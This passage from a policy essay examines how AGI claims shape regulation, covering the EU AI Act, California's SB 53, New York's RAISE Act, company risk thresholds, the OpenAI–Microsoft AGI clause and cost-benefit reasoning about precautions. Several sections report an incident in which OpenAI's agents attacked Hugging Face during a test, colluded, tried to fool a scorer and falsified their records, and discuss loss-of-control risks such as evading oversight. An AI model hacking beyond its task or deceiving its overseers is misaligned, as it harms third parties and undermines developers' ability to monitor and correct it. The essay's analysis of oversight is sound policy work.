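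| Presuming value-neutrality | People treat political choices as technical problems | Engineers try to build a machine that distributes resources fairly, although people disagree about what is fair |
| Goal lottery | Luck, money and available data determine the goal, whatever its merits | Researchers use consumer and social media data because there is so much of it |
| Generality debt | People postpone difficult decisions because they expect a general system to make them later | Companies use more energy now in the hope that AGI will solve climate change |
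| Normalised exclusion | Most of the people affected have no say in the goal | Trade unions have little influence, although AGI's developers expect it to transform work |

Five of the traps could do the same damage whether or not AGI is possible, because they concern how people pursue the goal. The exception is generality debt, which is a bet that AGI will arrive. Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and waits ten years for AGI before it begins to cut. If AGI doesn't arrive and the country then makes the cuts it could have made at the start, the delay will have added a billion tonnes to its total emissions.

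The proposed remedies are specificity, pluralism and inclusion. Governments would fund research with clearly stated aims, draw on many disciplines and communities, and consult the people a system will affect. Salvaggio reports that many researchers have similar priorities. In the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's survey, 77 per cent of respondents preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly.

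Specific aims don't always produce the best tools, though. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that large language models have made it fairly easy to build a translation program, which once took a great deal of specialised work. A funder who supported only narrow translation projects might have missed the method that worked best. The advice is more convincing as a reason to make researchers say how they will judge success than as a reason to reject general methods.

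### Does attention to AGI distract from other problems?

Mueller's subtitle calls AGI an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance". Distraction could mean that the public worries less about present harms, that other research gets less money, or that legislators have less time for other laws, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim about public concern in a 2025 paper in *PNAS*. They ran three survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their analysis plans in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms, or emphasised its benefits, and then reported how concerned they were about different risks.

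The headlines about catastrophe increased participants' concern about catastrophe without reducing their concern about immediate harms. Participants were also much more worried about immediate harms than about threats to human existence. These results are good evidence against the idea that more fear of extinction must mean less concern about discrimination or misinformation.

The experiments measured people's stated views rather than their behavior, and they didn't measure the effect of years of such headlines. They also don't address the claims about money and time. A person can worry about both extinction and deepfakes, but money that a research agency spends on one is not available for the other, and the same is true of the time a committee spends on hearings.

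Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that AGI attracts money through "deep hype". Ordinary hype tends to be short-lived because people can see whether a product works. If a company promises better insulin and the trials fail, it will struggle to recover. Deep hype makes much grander promises about a distant and indefinite future, so nobody can check them now. AGI suits deep hype because people are unsure what the term means, what the machine would be for, when it will arrive and what it will be worth. A company that misses its target date can choose another date or another definition. Venture capitalists help keep the promise alive because they look for exceptional growth and can tolerate years without profit.

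This is a plausible account, but Belsunces Gonçalves bases it on statements and documents from leading promoters of AGI. It does not measure how much money the promises attracted or what investors would otherwise have done with it. Some investors may simply have liked AI companies' products. Private investors who gave up on AGI might put their money into property or oil instead of research on discrimination.

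Public spending is a better test of whether AGI research displaces other work, since a government has to choose between research projects. The AI Now Institute cites the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars in the hope of general advances in AI. AI Now calls it a failure even by its own standards. The example shows that governments can waste money on ambitious AI projects, but not that other research lost funding as a result. Suppose excitement about AGI raises a research budget from $100 million to $150 million, and $40 million goes to AGI. Other projects then get $110 million, which is more than before. If the budget stays at $100 million, they get only $60 million. To tell whether other projects lost money, we need to know how large the whole budget would have been without AGI research.

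The evidence about legislation is mixed too. Hanna and Bender argue that promises of AGI helped motivate a plan to stop American states from regulating AI for ten years, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025. But supporters also argued that companies would struggle to comply with fifty different sets of rules, and the Senate removed the plan by 99 votes to 1. In 2024, California's legislature spent months on a bill about catastrophic risks from advanced models, but Newsom vetoed it. In the same month, he signed 17 other bills about generative AI, on subjects such as deepfakes. The dispute over catastrophe didn't prevent those laws, though it may have delayed or weakened others.

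Some politicians want to put the largest dangers first. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari said Congress's "top priority" must be to rein in the leading laboratories, pause advanced development and ban superintelligence. If Congress did what she asks, other bills might well have to wait, but her demand doesn't show that this has happened. A fair test would compare the time legislators now spend on different AI risks with the time they spent before AGI became a popular subject.

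Lindsay worries more specifically that excitement about AGI distracts from practical problems with military automation. For example, commanders might expect too much of AI and so start a war that the system can't win. A defence ministry could test for this problem by checking whether its exercises include failures of the AI systems it plans to use, which would be worth doing whatever it believes about AGI.

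### One model with thousands of uses

The main objection to regulating only the uses of AI is that one general-purpose model can serve thousands of uses, and it can have faults that only its developer can correct. Suppose 2,000 companies build products on a model that sometimes reveals personal information from its training data. If each company tries to block the leaks and 90 per cent succeed, 200 products will still leak. The developer could fix all 2,000 products by correcting the model once. A banking regulator can order a bank to stop using the model but can't retrain it.

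A case that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss shows how the two kinds of regulation depend on each other. Epic, a hospital software company, developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are often used to treat sepsis. In effect, the tests included a clue that would come too late to be useful. Studies in hospitals revealed the failure, but only Epic could redesign the tool for every hospital.

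Use-based rules can also take effect too late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before their main model had any customers or approved use, so a medical or financial regulator would have had no reason to examine the model.

Sceptics reply that most dangers don't lie in the model itself. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in an essay that safety is not a property of a model, because the same output can be harmless or harmful depending on who uses it and how. A message asking customers to log in and check their accounts is useful when a bank sends it and fraudulent when a criminal does. The model has no way to distinguish the two cases, but an email provider may be able to see that the message comes from a suspicious address. A law that made developers responsible for every later use would demand the impossible, because they can't know all the settings in which people will use a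 general-purpose model.

This reply is strong when the danger depends on context, as it does with fraud. It is weaker for an agent that breaks into other companies' computers when a task proves impossible, because every product built on the model can inherit that tendency. Mueller could answer that existing law sometimes covers suppliers too. When airbags made by the Japanese company Takata began to explode, American road safety regulators dealt with Takata as well as the many carmakers that had installed them, and tens of millions of airbags had to be replaced. But airbags belong to one industry with one main regulator. A language model can be part of a bank's help desk, a hospital's records system and a school's homework tool, and none of their regulators has clear responsibility for the model.

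Capability-based rules would fill that gap, but a model's test scores don't show what harm it will do in a particular job, and a small, specialised model may be more dangerous in the wrong hands than a large general one. Use-based categories can be just as crude. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an insurer might use AI to decide claims or merely to read scanned forms, so it makes little sense to treat all AI in insurance as high-risk.

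Governments should assign each duty to whoever can carry it out. A hospital can check whether a tool works on its own patients, and a developer can check whether its agents stay within their instructions and correct them if they don't. Mueller's approach works well for the first duty. The second requires governments to have some authority over developers, but not necessarily the power to decide who may train a model. Narayanan and Kapoor already support transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems and legal protection for employees who report dangers, so they are closer to accepting such authority than their criticism of licensing might suggest.

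## Do today's rules depend on AGI being possible?

Proof that AGI is impossible would free hardly any company from a legal duty. The European Union's AI Act and the new laws in California and New York cover systems based on how they are used, how wide a range of tasks they can do, or how much computing power was used to train them. None of these laws requires a system to match human abilities before it applies. A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft did depend on AGI, and it caused enough trouble that the two companies replaced it.

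### Autonomy in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers any "AI system". The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, describes this as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The Act's opening recitals explain how to read its articles. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 12*, autonomy here means "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some ability to operate without human intervention. Only a small amount of this operational autonomy is needed, such as that of a spam filter that sorts messages on its own.

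Since so much software runs unattended, this part of the definition excludes very little. Another part excludes much more, by requiring the system to infer from its input how to produce its output. The recital leaves out software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. If one auction bot raises its bid by €5 until it reaches €500, and another learned its bidding strategy from thousands of past auctions, both can spend money for days without approval, but only the second is an AI system under the Act. If an EU government copied Australia's Robodebt program, which simply averaged yearly income, the copy would probably fall outside the Act too, and its victims would have to rely on other laws.

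The definition also covers systems with "explicit or implicit objectives", which, according to the recital, may differ from the purpose the provider intended. A misaligned system therefore still counts as an AI system, whether or not machines can have goals of their own.

Meeting this definition brings few duties by itself. The heavier duties depend on what a system is used for, such as choosing between job applicants or deciding who gets credit. This use-based approach is close to the kind of regulation Milton Mueller prefers.

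### Generality in the EU's AI Act

The Act also requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to document the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. It defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Unlike the usual definitions of AGI, this one doesn't compare the model with people.

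"Significant generality" is still vague. In the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), officials decided that they couldn't list every ability such a model needs. They adopted a rough test instead. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines apply the test to several imaginary models:

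| Model | Training operations | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on a broad range of text | $10^{24}$ | Probably |
| Language model that can do only a few tasks | $10^{22}$ | No |
| Speech transcriber | $10^{24}$ | No: it passes the test, but does only one kind of task |
| Chess program | $10^{24}$ | No |
| Weather model | $10^{24}$ | No |

The threshold is roughly what developers use to train a model with a billion numerical settings on a large amount of data. Training takes about six operations per setting for each token of text, so a billion settings and 17 trillion tokens come to

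$$6 \times 10^9 \times 1.7 \times 10^{13} \approx 10^{23}$$

Computing power alone can't settle whether a model is general-purpose, because a company can use an enormous amount of it on one narrow skill, such as transcribing speech. The guidelines therefore allow exceptions in both directions, so a small but unusually versatile model would count too. They single out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which is similar to Blaise Agüera y Arcas's reason for thinking that language models are already general. But the Commission doesn't need to agree with him that they are AGI. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

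### The most advanced models

Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have the strictest duties. They must test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, officials presume that a model has them if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations.

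The three thresholds in European and American law are easier to picture as training time on a large cluster. If training used a fifth of the capacity of 100,000 chips that can each perform 4,000 trillion operations a second, it would pass $10^{23}$ operations in about 21 minutes and $10^{25}$ in a day and a half. It would take about two weeks to pass $10^{26}$, the threshold in California and New York.

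The EU's standard is relative. The Commission does not tie "most advanced" to any fixed ability and expects the level that qualifies to change over time. If AI permanently stopped improving far short of human ability, the best models would still count as the most advanced, and their providers would still have these duties.

A provider can contest the classification, but it has to show that its model doesn't match the most advanced models or, exceptionally, that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason. Proving that the model isn't AGI wouldn't help. Promising good safeguards isn't enough either, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing the risk, not as evidence that there is none. The Commission can also add a model that falls below the threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent.

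Computing power is a crude measure of a model's generality. Recital 111, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for thresholds that are "strong predictors of generality", but the guidelines describe computing power as an imperfect proxy for it. Better algorithms could produce a dangerous model with less computing power, and an inefficient developer could pass the threshold with a mediocre one. These are good objections to the threshold, but they don't depend on whether AGI is feasible.

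### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

Providers of these models can sign a Code of Practice to help show that they comply. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, those who follow it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

Even loss of control, the risk that sounds most like a fear about AGI, doesn't require a model that can do everything a person can. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Among the tendencies that might contribute, the Code lists resistance to having goals modified, "colluding" with other AI systems and acting without reasonable regard for the law. OpenAI's agents did at least the last two when they attacked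 Hugging Face.

A critic like Mueller could say some items on the list still attribute human motives to software. The Code puts "goal-pursuing" and "power-seeking" in quotation marks, which suggests its drafters were uneasy about the words too. But developers can test whether a model obstructs a shutdown without deciding whether it wants power.

The harder problem is doing the tests well. The Code requires external validity, meaning that results must hold outside the test, and none of the 19 studies of loss of control that Uuk and colleagues reviewed did well on this. A developer may be able to meet the requirement by documenting how the test differs from real conditions, but it could do that honestly and still learn little about what its model will do when customers use it. Uuk and colleagues recommend that regulators fund better tests, without dismissing the risk or taking resources from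 dangers for which the evidence is stronger.

Another gap in the Act is that its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they go on the market. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The guidelines partly close this gap by treating everything a developer builds from one large initial training run as the same model. The duties may therefore have applied to the research model if it shared that run with a product sold in Europe. Otherwise, OpenAI could argue that the model was exempt.

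### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. All developers of frontier models must publish some basic facts about each one. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

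A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model has to do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human", without meaningful human oversight;
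- evade the control of its developer or user.

All three could happen with a machine well short of AGI. The second also avoids, at least at first, the question of whether a machine can have intentions. But murder normally requires a certain state of mind, so a court might still have to decide what state of mind to imagine behind the machine's conduct.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If the attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage, as seems likely, this part of the law would not have required a report.

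OpenAI might still have had to report the incident, because the law also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The law excludes tests designed to elicit deception, but that exclusion may not apply because OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability when they tried to fool a scorer and falsify their records. Someone would still have to show that the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely. An incident that is alarming evidence about AI agents can therefore fall below the reporting threshold of a law about agents that escape control.

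California's law applies to models that never go on sale, while the EU's may not. California's covers the development and internal use of these models, and it requires large developers to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed a first version in December 2025, and legislators then replaced it with one much closer to California's law. The new version has the same threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, and the law firm Davis Polk notes that it also treats evading the control of a developer or user as a catastrophic risk. The main difference for developers may be the reporting deadline. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

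Both states' laws focus on the companies that train the largest models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company that only uses someone else's model or builds a product on it isn't a frontier developer under New York's law. The laws also don't cover narrow systems. Software that designs toxic molecules might help a poisoner more than a chatbot would, but it isn't a foundation model and needs far fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. A legislator who believed AGI was impossible would have more reason to worry about this omission, because specialised tools would then make up a larger share of the danger.

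### Company thresholds

The largest developers also have their own rules about when a model needs stronger safeguards. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development, since it could do harm before anyone outside the company used it.

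A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at this level in September 2026, and didn't have to decide whether it was AGI to do so. Astra failed at more than half of the business tasks on AutomationBench, so a model can need a company's strictest safeguards against hacking while still being unreliable at office work.

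The Critical level for self-improvement comes closer to requiring AGI. A model could reach it by being a better AI researcher than any person, or by greatly speeding up progress from one generation of models to the next. If machines could never judge which research ideas were worth pursuing, models might never reach this level. But a machine that could do AI research and nothing else would reach it, so even this level doesn't require the full range of human abilities.

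Companies choose their own thresholds, run the tests and can change the rules, which is an obvious weakness. California's law makes the thresholds somewhat firmer by requiring a large developer to define them for catastrophic risk, publish them and comply with the plan that contains them. If the developer materially changes the plan, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could still choose weak thresholds, or even write "when we have built AGI" into its plan, in which case its obligations would depend on a term that legislators had kept out of the law.

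### The contract that did depend on AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft tried something like this in an agreement under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the idea back to 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and became its preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI technologies". The definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter was so vague that a court would have struggled to tell when OpenAI had achieved it.

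The companies tried two ways of making the event more definite. In 2023, according to documents reported by The Information in December 2024, they agreed that AGI would arrive when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Accountants could apply that test, but it had little to do with general intelligence. A company could earn $100 billion from excellent narrow software, while a machine that matched people at everything might earn nothing if its owner gave it away. This version of the clause could therefore have taken effect even if AGI had been proved impossible.

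In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI switched to expert judgment, so an independent panel would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft (2025) announced that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with it until the panel did so. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI without OpenAI, which TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* describes as a major change from an earlier ban.

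This arrangement gave each company a financial interest in how AGI was defined. If OpenAI earned $50 billion a year and owed Microsoft a fifth of it, each year's delay in verifying AGI would earn Microsoft $10 billion and cost OpenAI the same amount. The panel would have had to decide what counts as AGI, which researchers have disputed for decades. If AGI were impossible, the panel could never have verified it, so the revenue share would have continued until the companies renegotiated. The research rights would still have expired, because they also had an end date.

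In April 2026, the companies also set dates for the other terms. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI will share revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads this phrase as the end of the AGI clause, and The Decoder also reports that the clause is gone. A little over four months later, Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era", a remark that could have started a dispute over billions of dollars under the old terms.

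Doker (2025), in *The Wicked Nature of AGI*, explains that the term causes trouble in law because people need settled definitions to know their rights and duties, and AGI has no agreed definition. Doker nevertheless wants governments to develop flexible rules specifically for AGI before it arrives, and worries that officials treat it as just a stronger version of today's software. The contract's history suggests a simpler course, at least for deciding when a duty begins. An AGI sold in Europe would almost certainly count as one of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the strictest rules for those models would apply without anyone having to declare it AGI. The American laws are less certain to cover it, since somebody might train an AGI with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. Legislators could fix that by adding tests of ability, still without defining AGI.

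### Which rules need AGI?

The rules fall into three groups according to what has to exist before they can apply.

| What has to exist | Rules | Effect of a proof that AGI is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | The version of the OpenAI–Microsoft clause with an expert panel, replaced in April 2026 | The panel could never have verified AGI |
| Capable general-purpose models | The EU's duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk; SB 53; the RAISE Act | None: the models already exist |
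| Neither | The EU's rules for particular uses of AI; OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity | None: a narrow system could be enough |

Diplomats and politicians now use the word "superintelligence" too, but this hasn't created a fourth group. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is voluntary, so a company that ignored it wouldn't be breaking a law. The dialogue on superintelligence between the United States and China is a forum for talks and imposes no duties on developers.

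A rule can still apply after losing some of its justification. If AGI were impossible, providers covered by the EU's rules would still have to assess loss of control, but legislators might reasonably want them to focus less on models that can outsmart all humans and more on agents that break into other companies' servers. California has a procedure for considering such changes. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must review the evidence and recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that a definition covers them and whether outsiders can verify this. The threshold of more than $10^{26}$ operations meets both criteria fairly well, but a definition based on "AGI" would meet neither.

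## How should policy be made while the question is open?

A government that waits for proof of whether AGI is feasible lets companies keep building more capable systems in the meantime. It can instead decide without proof, as it would about flood defences, by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it is likely to prevent.

### A simple rule

Suppose a danger would cause an expected loss of $L$ if it turned out to be real. The probability that it is real is $p$, and a precaution that costs $C$ would remove a share $e$ of the loss. The precaution is worth taking if

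$$p \times e \times L > C$$

The table applies this rule to AI agents that escape human control. All the figures are invented, including a loss of €1,000 billion.

| Precaution | Cost | Share of loss removed | Value if p is 1% | Value if p is 20% | Value if p is 80% | Worth taking if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting serious incidents | €0.1bn | 2% | €0.2bn | €4bn | €16bn | 0.5% |
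| Better security for models | €5bn | 10% | €1bn | €20bn | €80bn | 5% |
| Long pause in advanced training | €300bn | 60% | €6bn | €120bn | €480bn | 50% |
| Warning labels on AI products | €2bn | 0.1% | €0.01bn | €0.2bn | €0.8bn | Never |

Incident reporting is worth its cost at all three probabilities and warning labels are not worth theirs at any, so people who disagree about $p$ needn't argue about either. Security is worth its cost at 20 and 80 per cent but not at 1 per cent, and a pause is worth its cost only at 80 per cent. The last column gives the break-even probability, $C/(eL)$. For security this is 5 per cent, so a government deciding about security needs to know only whether $p$ is above that.

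The probability that AGI is possible differs from $p$. Suppose a danger requires AGI. Someone who thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that AGI will exist, and a 25 per cent chance that it would then cause this harm, has a $p$ of 20 per cent. Survey forecasts of AGI therefore can't be used as $p$ in the rule. If a danger doesn't require AGI, doubts about AGI don't lower $p$.

### Two ways to be wrong

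| | The danger is real | The danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| The government acts | The precaution prevents some of the harm | False alarm: the government pays for nothing and may lose useful technology |
| The government doesn't act | Missed alarm: the harm happens in full and may be permanent | Nothing is lost |

In the example, a false alarm about security wastes €5 billion. A missed alarm loses €95 billion, the €100 billion that security would have saved minus its cost. Since a missed alarm is 19 times worse, a government should accept up to 19 false alarms for each real one, which means acting if $p$ is above 5 per cent. For the pause, either error costs €300 billion, so $p$ has to be above 50 per cent.

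Uuk and colleagues describe the same two errors for regulators. Regulators who overestimate the risk of losing control of AI may neglect more immediate and measurable harms. If they underestimate it, safeguards may fall behind what the systems can do. Uuk and colleagues argue that regulators can't rely on probabilities alone when the probability is unknown, the harm might be irreversible and there is little precedent.

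### Problems with the rule

We can estimate the chance of a flood from long records of a river's height, but there are no such records for machines that match people. New evidence may not bring opinions closer together. Oldenburg and colleagues argue that realists, who believe in a single universal intelligence, and pluralists, who don't, draw opposite conclusions from the same results. Suppose a realist and a pluralist both put $p$ at 20 per cent, and a new model then does well on many different tests. The realist thinks this result is four times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, so she raises her estimate to 50 per cent. The pluralist thinks it is equally likely either way and stays at 20. Realists also tend to favour capability-based regulation, while pluralists tend to favour rules for each application.

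Very large losses cause another problem. If we price human extinction at €1,000 trillion, removing a tenth of the risk is worth €100 million even if $p$ is one in a million. The verdict then depends on the price chosen for extinction and on whether $p$ is one in a million or one in a billion, which we have no good way to tell. A critic could use the same reasoning to oppose the precaution, by claiming a tiny chance that it would lead to extinction, perhaps by delaying the cure for a future plague. It seems sensible to ignore such tiny probabilities unless there is some evidence for how the harm would come about, but a 1 per cent chance backed by evidence should still count.

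Precautions can also do harm beyond their financial cost. If only three companies have a licence to train advanced models, they gain power over everyone who depends on AI. Restrictions may delay a useful drug, and a country that suspects its rivals of ignoring a pause may secretly speed up its own work. Suppose a licensing scheme costs €5 billion and, at a $p$ of 20 per cent, prevents €20 billion of expected harm. If it also adds a 2 per cent chance that someone will abuse the concentrated power and do €1,000 billion of damage, its total expected cost rises to €25 billion, which is more than the expected harm it prevents.

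### Measures that help either way

Some precautions have a benefit, $B$, that doesn't depend on $p$. The rule then becomes

$$p \times e \times L + B > C$$

If better security also prevents €6 billion of ordinary theft and spying, it is worth its €5 billion cost even if $p$ is zero. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky points out that many threats call for the same protection of a model's weights (its numerical settings). Anyone who steals the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. Strong security would therefore help against terrorists and foreign spies, and probably against some risks that nobody has thought of yet.

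Incident reports are useful in a similar way, because a regulator can learn from a failure whether a misaligned agent or a badly written payroll program caused it. Outside testers can catch ordinary faults as well as dangerous abilities. In *Singapore Consensus*, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) set out research priorities that they developed with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. They identify "areas of mutual interest", such as risk thresholds and methods of evaluating risk, in which rival companies and countries gain by sharing what they know, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety. They also want more precise measurements, since a developer who can measure a risk accurately can use a smaller safety margin.

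But measures that everyone can accept may not be enough. In the invented example, reporting and security together remove only 12 per cent of the loss. If the danger is real, a government that adopted only these two measures would leave most of the danger in place.

### If-then commitments

People who disagree about whether a danger will appear can still agree on what to do if it does. Karnofsky, who helped develop this idea in 2023, calls such agreements if-then commitments. Under these commitments, if a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer will delay release or further development until certain safeguards are in place.

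His main example is a model that could act as an expert adviser to someone trying to make a chemical or biological weapon. The "if" part is a tripwire, an ability that triggers the commitment. He suggests setting it at the point where the model would give a malicious person a substantial chance of success, perhaps more than 10 per cent. The person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no specialist knowledge. Under the "then" part, the developer may release the model only in a form from which even a determined user can't get such advice, and must store it where terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal it. A developer that can't meet these requirements shouldn't release the model or even keep it.

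Someone who expects the ability soon can support this commitment because it will soon bring in safeguards. Someone who thinks it will never appear can support it because it will cost little more than the tests. In the invented example, suppose developers spend $T$ = €0.5 billion on testing and begin the pause only if the tests find the danger. The commitment is worth making if

$$p \times (eL - C) > T$$

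The pause prevents €600 billion of harm and costs €300 billion, so $p$ needs to exceed only about 0.17 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a pause that starts today.

This result assumes perfect tests and a pause that works just as well when it starts later. If $p$ is 1 per cent, the commitment has an expected gain of €3 billion before the cost of testing. But if the tests wrongly set off the pause in 5 per cent of cases where there is no danger, the expected cost of false alarms is about €15 billion. So people who disagree about $p$ have to agree on the tests before they can agree on a commitment.

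Good tests are hard to design. The ideal experiment would have novices try to make a real weapon, some with the model's help and some without, but nobody could responsibly run it. Karnofsky describes some substitutes. Novices could do similar laboratory work with a harmless organism, or a human expert could play the part of a future model and answer their questions by text message, which would show where advice helps most. Testers usually use a much cheaper method and ask the model questions about biology or chemistry that are easier than advising on a weapon. A model that does badly probably couldn't advise competently, but one that does well may still not be dangerous. Testers can also miss an ability that appears only with better prompts or tools, so developers may need to act before a model reaches the tripwire.

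The approach suits sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. If officials gradually hand over more decisions to software, for instance, it is hard to name an ability that should trigger a response.

### When a company sets its own tripwires

Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is for one company to keep such a commitment. Its Responsible Scaling Policy originally required it to pause if it lacked the necessary safeguards, but the company loosened the policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic argued that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead. In the rule's terms, $e$ is small when rivals carry on. Anthropic also said that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because the declaration would trigger expensive safeguards or even a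 pause.

The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the company abandoned a commitment not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Karnofsky supported the change. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he explains that one original aim was to make companies work urgently on safeguards, which required only that falling short would be embarrassing. Embarrassment is a weak deterrent when a company stands to lose its market to a rival. In a reply to a reader, Karnofsky says he had always expected if-then commitments to work through government policy and had discussed escape clauses, which let a company stop complying if a rival that ignores the rules is close to overtaking it. He had warned in his 2024 paper that voluntary commitments were unlikely to be enough.

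A national law that applied to every developer would reduce the competitive problem, but it would not bind rivals abroad. Independent testers would have less reason than developers to overlook a crossed threshold. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* therefore suggests that states sign a treaty that takes effect when models acquire specified dangerous abilities. Signatories would have an interest in checking one another's compliance. One reader objects that this means racing to the brink and hoping to be able to stop. The objection is strong if dangerous abilities could appear suddenly, because inspectors and safeguards take years to set up and states would have to start before they needed them.

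### Keeping options open and paying for evidence

A government that is unsure can also avoid decisions that are hard to reverse. For example, once a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy. If the company waits three months while others test the model, it can still publish later. Precautions can be hard to reverse too, because an agency with emergency powers or a company with a protected market will resist losing them. Legislators can limit this problem by making new powers expire unless they vote to renew them.

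Waiting is more useful if someone is collecting evidence in the meantime. Suppose a study could establish for certain whether the danger in the example was real. At a $p$ of 20 per cent, the rule is not to pause. The study would reveal the one case in five in which pausing brings a net gain of €300 billion, so it is worth up to €60 billion. At 80 per cent, the rule is to pause, and the study is again worth up to €60 billion because it would prevent a pointless pause in one case out of five. At 1 per cent, it is worth only €3 billion. Evidence is more valuable the more likely it is to change the decision, so both sides have a reason to pay for it unless they are almost certain.

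No real study could be that reliable, but Uuk and colleagues point out that some tests would serve two purposes, since an AI system's ability to persuade people or copy itself matters whether the system acts on its own or helps a criminal. They would prioritize tests of what models do over tests that ask models about themselves, whose results are harder to interpret.

Safety institutes already differ in which risks they work on. South Korea's includes loss of control, while its American counterpart concentrates on weapons and cyberattacks. Uuk and colleagues advise regulators to give each risk attention in proportion to the evidence for it, without demanding the same standard of evidence for every risk. Loss of control has complicated causes, so the evidence for it may look weaker than the evidence for a simpler danger that is no more serious. This advice is reasonable, but it could become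 an excuse for never giving up on a theory. Regulators could guard against that by stating beforehand which results would lead them to give a risk less attention.

### What two opposing camps agree on

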